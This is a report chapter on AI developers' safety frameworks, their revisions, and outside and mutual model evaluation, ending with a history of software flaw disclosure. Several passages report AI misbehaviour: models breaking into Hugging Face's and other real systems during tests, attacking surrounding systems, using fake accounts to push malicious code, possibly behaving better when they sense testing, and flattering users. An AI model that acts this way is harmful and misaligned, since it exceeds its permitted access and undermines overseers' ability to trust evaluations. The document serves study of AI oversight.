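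The companies mostly worry about the same dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Several developers describe the biological threshold in nearly the same terms, as help for someone with a basic scientific education. But Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, and Meta leaves out automated AI research. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory results, so its framework has little in common with Anthropic's.

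### Sixteen companies and the White House

Developers had already made promises of this kind to the American government. Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company scored a point on an item if the researchers found company documents, published by the end of 2024, showing it had kept that promise.

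The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

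The figure for model weights looks worse than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company with good security has reason to keep the details secret from thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the leading companies might have done the same things without a pledge. OpenAI, for example, published its GPT-4 system card four months before it signed.

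A stronger finding is that the White House created no way to monitor the promises. In the repeated game between two developers, cooperation depended on how quickly each could detect the other's cheating. Here, nobody outside the companies could be sure of detecting it at all, and the wording was often too vague to show what counted as cheating. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its word, for instance in a public report six months later.

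### What the companies rewrote

Safety frameworks are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can compare one version with the next.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model without adequate safeguards | 2024: the company will not train or deploy it | 2026: the company promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI: highest threshold for hacking | 2023: the model can find and exploit serious flaws in all software projects | 2025: it can do so in many well-protected critical systems |
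| OpenAI: highest threshold for AI research | 2023: the model can do AI research by itself, such as finding a way to double efficiency | 2025: it is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| OpenAI: persuasion | 2023: one of four tracked risks | 2025: no longer tracked |

OpenAI lowered the threshold for its top hacking level, which hardly any system could have met under the 2023 wording, and raised the one for AI research. In 2023, persuasion had its own Critical level, for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that no society-wide response could cope with such a model, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems.

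OpenAI said it revised the framework because it expected its models to become dangerous soon, was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep pace, and had learned from a year of experience and from other companies' frameworks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but said the sections on safeguards committed the company to little, because they did not specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

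In 2025, OpenAI also added a provision about competitors. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more careful than the rival. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

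Anthropic's policy had contained a narrow exception from the start. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. A 2024 footnote extended the exception to cases where any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company rebuilt the whole policy around the problem of competitors without such safeguards. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

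Anthropic justifies this with a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It has also required itself to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

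Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams predicts the most danger. Both also require good information about rivals, and companies work hard to keep that information secret. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

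People who follow the company disagreed about whether it had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, expected such criticism. On the day the new policy came out, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he conceded that people could easily have got a different impression. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considered it better to admit constraints than to leave in place promises that the company would not honour, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

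That fear is reasonable, because a clause about careless rivals changes the baseline a company uses to measure danger. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the tools of 2021, so a model does not become acceptable just because last year's model was nearly as bad. If the company can also consider what rivals have released, the baseline changes with their releases. Developers could then loosen their limits in response to one another, and the most careless company would in effect set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival slows this down but does not prevent it.

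California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) describes its compliance with these rules in a separate document, and Anthropic does the same where the law goes beyond its own policy. Both companies can still revise the commitments that the law does not require.

### OpenAI reaches its own limit

In August 2026 a model reached one of OpenAI's highest thresholds for the first time. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. The company ordered stricter security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It had already interrupted some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July.

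*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the restrictions were very expensive and greatly delayed OpenAI's research, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. The company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level but judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

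So the threshold changed what OpenAI did at a time when it stood to lose ground to its rivals, and the company did not excuse the release by pointing to what others were doing. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required development to halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but some training and testing of Astra continued while the company was strengthening those safeguards. OpenAI could answer that this work already met the stricter controls, but it had written those controls itself within weeks and then decided that they were good enough.

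It offered substantial evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But outsiders could not tell from the framework whether 91.5% was enough, or whether 80% would have delayed the release.

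OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Most of the document dates back to 2023, and models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes the report.

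### Drift or learning

A company can become less safe without breaking any of its rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had noticed on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers who feared that cold weather would make the seals fail had to prove the flight unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it safe. Vaughan stressed that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

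Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are in a similar position. They look for four causes of drift:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Managers take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Overseers grow too close to those they oversee. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

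NASA had mature procedures that its managers could depart from, but AI developers write their standards while they build the product. Whatever the leading companies do becomes normal, and nobody notices a deviation. A developer can then complete every test, sign every report and still accept more risk with each model. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review roughly once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

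Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They chose famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but many other organisations must have relaxed a rule, been right to do so and never faced an inquiry.

Revision also lets developers correct early mistakes. In 2023 nobody had run a safety framework before, and some of the first rules turned out to be bad. Anthropic originally required a full assessment of its models after every three months of accumulated improvements. It changed this to six months in 2024 because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic likewise presented its 2026 rewrite of the policy as the result of more than two years' experience (Anthropic (2026)).

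Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting when they revise their frameworks. If they are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety and sometimes make the limits stricter. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched.

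The record so far is mixed. OpenAI tightened its hacking threshold in 2025 without an accident forcing it to, and it extended its monitoring in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. Both changes look like learning. But clauses about competitors have become more prominent at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is consistent with drift. An Anthropic revision of May 2025 is harder to classify. The company widened an exception in its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It did this eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This may well be correct, but the company could have made the same argument at any time in the previous twenty months.

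Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was a deliberate retreat, which fits neither description well. By Barkett and colleagues' test it counts as drift, because the company named competition as its reason. But Vaughan's engineers and managers did not realise that their standards had slipped, whereas Anthropic announced and explained the change. Game theory partly supports Anthropic's argument, since a company that stops alone may face the same catastrophe as one that races. A retreat made for this reason should be reversible. If competitors adopt strong safeguards, Anthropic's explanation will look sound if it restores its old limits, and like an excuse if it finds another reason to wait.

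Outsiders cannot always tell from the dates and wording of revisions why a company changed its framework, because a launch often produces new safety information and new commercial pressure in the same week. It would help more to know who inside the company asked for a change, whether they asked before or after a model failed a test, and what the safety staff said about it. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the revisions with the accounts of researchers who have left, several of whom say standards eroded as successive releases caused no visible harm. Former employees may have grievances, so their accounts are most credible when several who left at different times describe the same decision.

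## Testing by outsiders and by rivals

A company has a conflict of interest when it sets its own limits, runs its own tests and decides whether it has exceeded those limits. Outside testers can help, but they need the company to give them access, because an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers.

### From favour to expectation

OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, though few people would have complained if OpenAI had tested the model alone. The testers could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the final version.

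Governments then began to ask for access. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers accepted that governments should help test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to do the testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given the institute a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release.

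Testers with early access to a model need enough time to use it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that testing had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers also need the right to publish their findings. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

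By 2026 outsiders had much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might start operating without permission. They gave METR access to their best internal models, including models that no system card yet covered, as well as non-public information and the raw text in which the models reason before they answer.

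Government testers can also get access to a model with some of its safeguards off. Britain's institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the institute reported what went wrong in that test. Anthropic and the institute have since disagreed publicly over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A developer testing alone would have had little reason to raise that doubt publicly.

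In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff roughly the access of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as keeping two promises, the company's commitment a month earlier to stronger outside assessment and the pledge to work with independent evaluators that it and other companies made in a White House accord. OpenAI's arrangement with the Alignment Research Center in 2023 was a favour, but by late 2026 Anthropic was explaining its arrangements as something it owed to others, which Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires. Nobody has shown that a company would suffer much for refusing to work with outside evaluators.

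### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI (2025) explained that each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models behaved with weaker safeguards than customers would ordinarily encounter.

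OpenAI's main findings were:

| What OpenAI measured | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both perfect | o3 perfect |
| Obeying standing instructions when a user contradicts them | Slightly better than o3 | o3 close behind, the others further back |
| Holding to safety training under pressure | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini overall | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
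| Answering factual questions without making things up | Declined as many as 70%; low accuracy on the rest | o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more |
| Avoiding deception in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |

The factual test shows why a single safety score can mislead. A model that declines most questions gives few false answers but is of little use, and Claude was still often wrong when it did answer. OpenAI had switched off tools such as web browsing, so customers would probably have seen fewer errors from either company's models.

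Anthropic focused on how models behave in staged situations, looking for behaviors including flattery, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning inclined to pursue aims their developers did not intend. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Claude was more cautious about misuse but often flattered users and at times confirmed their delusions. A summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, puts o3 ahead of Claude Opus 4 on most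 measures.

That last result makes the exercise more credible, because Anthropic designed the tests and had no commercial reason to announce that a rival's model had beaten its flagship. OpenAI likewise published results in which Claude came out ahead. But neither set of results ranks the models fairly. OpenAI built one test from conversations in which people had got its own models to break their instructions, and replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did well, but the conversations did not test for its particular weaknesses.

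Both companies also learned about their tests. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about level once researchers corrected the grading program's errors. A company that looks only at its own models can easily miss such errors. OpenAI found Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" useful because they covered situations it did not usually test. It also found the tests straightforward to run, but concluded that shared software would make the next round easier. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic wanted the exercise to help the field mature and to establish best practices.

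The companies also had more ordinary reasons. OpenAI could cite a competitor's finding that its reasoning models were robust, which persuades customers better than its own claims. It had also launched GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out, and it answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by saying that the new model had improved. The tested models were already public and would soon seem outdated, so neither company risked delaying a launch. If Anthropic had found that an unreleased GPT-5 helped with misuse just as readily, OpenAI would have faced a much harder choice about letting Anthropic publish.

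### Why one exchange is not enough

An exchange like this gives a competitor a close look at a product. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the safety work. Even so, it is hard to write a contract that lets a rival's safety researchers study a model closely while keeping their colleagues from learning anything useful.

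The arrangement also becomes less efficient as more developers join. If five developers each tested the models of the other four, every round would take 20 sets of tests, whereas a single outside evaluator would need only five. OpenAI itself thought that independent bodies such as CAISI and the British institute were particularly valuable for standardising tests.

When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, each knew that the other was about to publish a report too. This may have kept both reports fair, because either company could respond to an unfair report with one of its own. It could equally tempt two companies to go easy on each other, and readers would have trouble telling a fair report from a lenient one. A third party that does not sell models has less to fear from retaliation, but it has to worry about losing access to the models it tests.

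### Private channels and public evidence

Companies can also share safety information without making it public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. If one company discovers a flaw that probably affects everyone's models, it can warn the others before attackers learn of it. But the Forum's members are rivals, so a private warning to them can provoke the speed-up that Ding's confidential channel was supposed to avoid.

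Outsiders cannot see how often the members use the agreement or how much information they withhold. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the Forum, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member when the Forum announced it. A member that hid a serious flaw from the others could escape blame as long as nobody found out.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which draws on interviews and workshops with experts from the Forum's members, recommends that developers publish some of the questions in a test and keep the rest hidden. Outside experts can then judge whether the test is any good, and later models cannot train on the hidden questions. The brief also warns that too much secrecy makes it harder for companies to agree on which precautions are necessary.

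Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publication matters more than private exchange even for communication between competitors. She wrote that companies find it socially and legally difficult to give competitors detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. She often talks to researchers who read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how to train or monitor a model, but who seldom find enough detail to copy a method and see whether it works. A private programme for sharing evidence between laboratories could in theory fill the gap, but she reported that people have tried this and found it very difficult.

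Her premise is that people know very little about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report good scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so she thinks it is too early to put much effort into verifying them. Evaluators should first produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but would no longer have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

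Publication would bring in scientists who do not work for an AI company. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from speed, so Cotra expects them to weigh the risk against the speed differently. Publication would also expose the evaluators to criticism. If an evaluator examines a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was thorough, and companies can pick the friendliest evaluator.

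This is close to the mutual scrutiny that Polanyi described among scientists. But published evidence can also help rivals and people who want to misuse a model. Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited staff and must let companies remove trade secrets. She offers METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in as a good example. The report described METR's methods but left out the instructions METR had given to the AI systems it used.

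A harder problem is that a company will show more to an evaluator who keeps secrets, so access competes with publication. Anthropic defends its own arrangement on that basis. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report evidence and conclusions. Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view. Two reviews that METR published in the following weeks show how much these aims can differ.

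### What METR saw, and what readers saw

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's assessments of its own models for a year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with METR's review, as practice for obligations the company might later have. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, internal papers, written answers and interviews for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

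In May 2026 METR (2026) criticized some of the evidence behind Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It published reviews of both the original report and a corrected version, and advised people to read the first review, so the criticism remained public after Anthropic corrected the text.

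Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued that August, made a more elaborate argument that the danger from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

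The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it gives little assurance about more capable models, which would need a new assessment.

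Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report, so readers of that version could not have reached all of the reviewers' conclusions themselves. The withheld examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public learned of this assessment without seeing the examples behind it.

METR saw far more evidence for its next assessment but could publish far less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, is the source of the estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic nearly twice as fast. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the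 right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Those redactions are easy to defend, since an explanation of how a company doubled its pace is about the most useful thing a rival could read. They are also a serious loss, because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would benefit from judging it for themselves. The headline finding may be enough for some purposes. Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedding evaluators so that rivals could learn how far each of them had got, which would require revealing a company's speed but not its methods.

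In an accompanying document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on this point. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two, and outsiders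 would not have known this without a reviewer who had read both versions.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while gathering records for METR in August 2026, the company found test transcripts that its own search had missed, and that these transcripts led it to a fourth case in which a model had broken into a real system.

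### Who pays, and who opens the door

Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot veto what they publish, which is a change from the terms of the October review. It can still insist on some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

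*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

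The point about revocable access is the strongest, because it would hold even if nobody at METR had a friend in the industry. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Anthropic's behaviour so far suggests that a harsh report does not lead to lost access, since it gave METR deeper access after the severe review in May. Dismissing METR now would also attract attention, which makes it harder for Anthropic to do. However, METR agreed in May, October and November that the risk in question was low. Anthropic has yet to show what it would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and the company wanted to use it anyway.

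Financial dependence is less of a concern with METR than with most evaluators, because it relies on donations. In 2025 it said that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free use of their models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm that is another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets these criteria less clearly, because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

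Admitting outsiders also creates security risks, because each one is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers can cite such risks in good faith or as an excuse to limit access.

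Another industry provides better evidence of what happens when companies choose their own inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories picked and paid tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to know how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging whether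 an AI model has hidden aims. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to let in, so their arrangement includes only some of the changes made in Gujarat.

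## Reporting flaws before publishing them, from software bugs to cryptography

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software seldom need permission, because they can buy a copy and examine it. But they have to decide whom to tell. If they publish a flaw, customers can protect themselves and the maker has to act, but criminals learn about it too. If they tell only the maker, it may do nothing. Programmers argued over this for about 25 years before most of them accepted coordinated disclosure, without legislators settling the matter.

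### From the worm to the 90-day rule

In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, copied itself across the early internet and crippled perhaps 6,000 computers, commonly guessed to be a tenth of the total. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of flaws, passed them to the makers in confidence and published a warning once a fix existed. It could not force makers to act quickly. Customers did not complain about flaws they had never heard of, and some makers left reports unaddressed for months or years.

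Scott Chasin set up a public mailing list, Bugtraq, in 1993 for people who had lost patience with software makers' slowness to fix reported flaws. Subscribers posted full details of flaws, sometimes with a program that exploited them. They argued that serious attackers already knew about the flaws and that only embarrassment got the makers to fix them. In 2001, after several worms had exploited published flaws, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

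By then individuals had begun writing compromise policies. In 2000 a security researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave a software maker five working days to answer a report of a flaw. He would hold off on publishing the flaw if the maker replied and kept him informed, but would publish it if the maker ignored him. That October, CERT announced that it would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not they had been fixed.

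An attempt to make such rules official failed. In February 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, makers would acknowledge a report within a week and usually repair the flaw within 30 days. Members objected that the task force should not regulate how people behave, and the two men soon withdrew the draft. Researchers kept setting their own policies. In 2010 Google's security staff proposed giving makers 60 days to repair a flaw, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from the people who find them, chose six months. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard on disclosure in February 2014 and revised it in 2018, but set no deadline for repairs.

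In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. The team gives a product's maker 90 days before publishing a flaw, and 90 days became the usual deadline. Google competed with companies the deadline affected, such as Microsoft and Apple, and had no authority over them, but it could publish without their agreement.

### Why a fixed deadline works

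The 90-day deadline is useful because everyone knows it, though nobody has shown that 90 days is better than 80 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling described such solutions in 1960 as focal points, which people choose because each expects the others to choose them. If a finder and a maker had to bargain over every flaw, the maker could always find a reason to ask for an exception. A standard number avoids most of that haggling. It also protects Google from the suspicion that it gives its rivals less time than it gives itself. In the terms used for AI practices, the number of days is a convention, but warning the maker first is a social norm, because a finder who skips the warning endangers other people and gets blamed for it.

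The deadline is also a threat. Suppose a quick fix costs a software maker $30,000 more than a slow one, and publication of an unfixed flaw would cost it $200,000 in lost business. The maker will hurry if it thinks the chance of publication is above 15%. If the finder decides each case on its merits, the maker may think the chance is lower than that, because publishing on day 90 would hurt the maker's customers and a conscientious finder would rather wait. Project Zero publishes automatically, and its reputation for doing so will help in hundreds of later cases, so makers believe the threat and Project Zero seldom has to carry it out.

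Google enforced its 90-day limit in January 2015, when it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait and complained publicly that customers could suffer. The next month Google kept the 90-day limit but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a fix.

Disclosure seems to speed up repairs. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues studied records from CERT and the security firm SecurityFocus, and reported in 2010 that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. The flaws were not made public at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that gets out early. Project Zero's own figures also suggest that disclosure speeds up repairs. Makers took 52 days on average to repair the flaws it reported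 in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one repair that year missed both the deadline and the grace period. Those figures have no comparison group and mostly cover large companies with security staff.

Releasing a fix can also lead to attacks. In a 2006 study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that attacks jumped when a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, and many customers are slow to install it.

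### More flaws than people can repair

Google has changed the rule several times since. In 2021 Project Zero began holding back technical details for 30 days after a timely repair, so that customers had time to install it. In July 2025 it started a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the product and the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details. Many products contain components that somebody else wrote, and a component's author may repair a flaw months before the companies that use the component pass the repair on. Those companies can learn from the early notice that a flaw has been reported and a repair may follow.

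AI puts a bigger strain on the 90-day rule, which suits a world in which finding flaws is slow, skilled work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to sort, check and repair them all. A team of volunteers who can repair five flaws a week will repair about 64 in 90 days. If an AI company sends them 300 on the same day, more than 230 will be overdue at the deadline. Publishing those would punish the volunteers for being too few, even though they had not been negligent.

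Volunteers had already started to object. In June 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of the widely used program libxml2, announced that he would no longer keep security reports secret until a deadline and would treat them like any other bug. Later that year the volunteers behind FFmpeg, video software that many other programs contain, complained after a Google AI tool found a flaw in their code for playing the files of a 1995 video game and Google started the 90-day countdown to publication without offering a fix. But attackers can use AI too, so a longer deadline gives them more time to find the same flaws.

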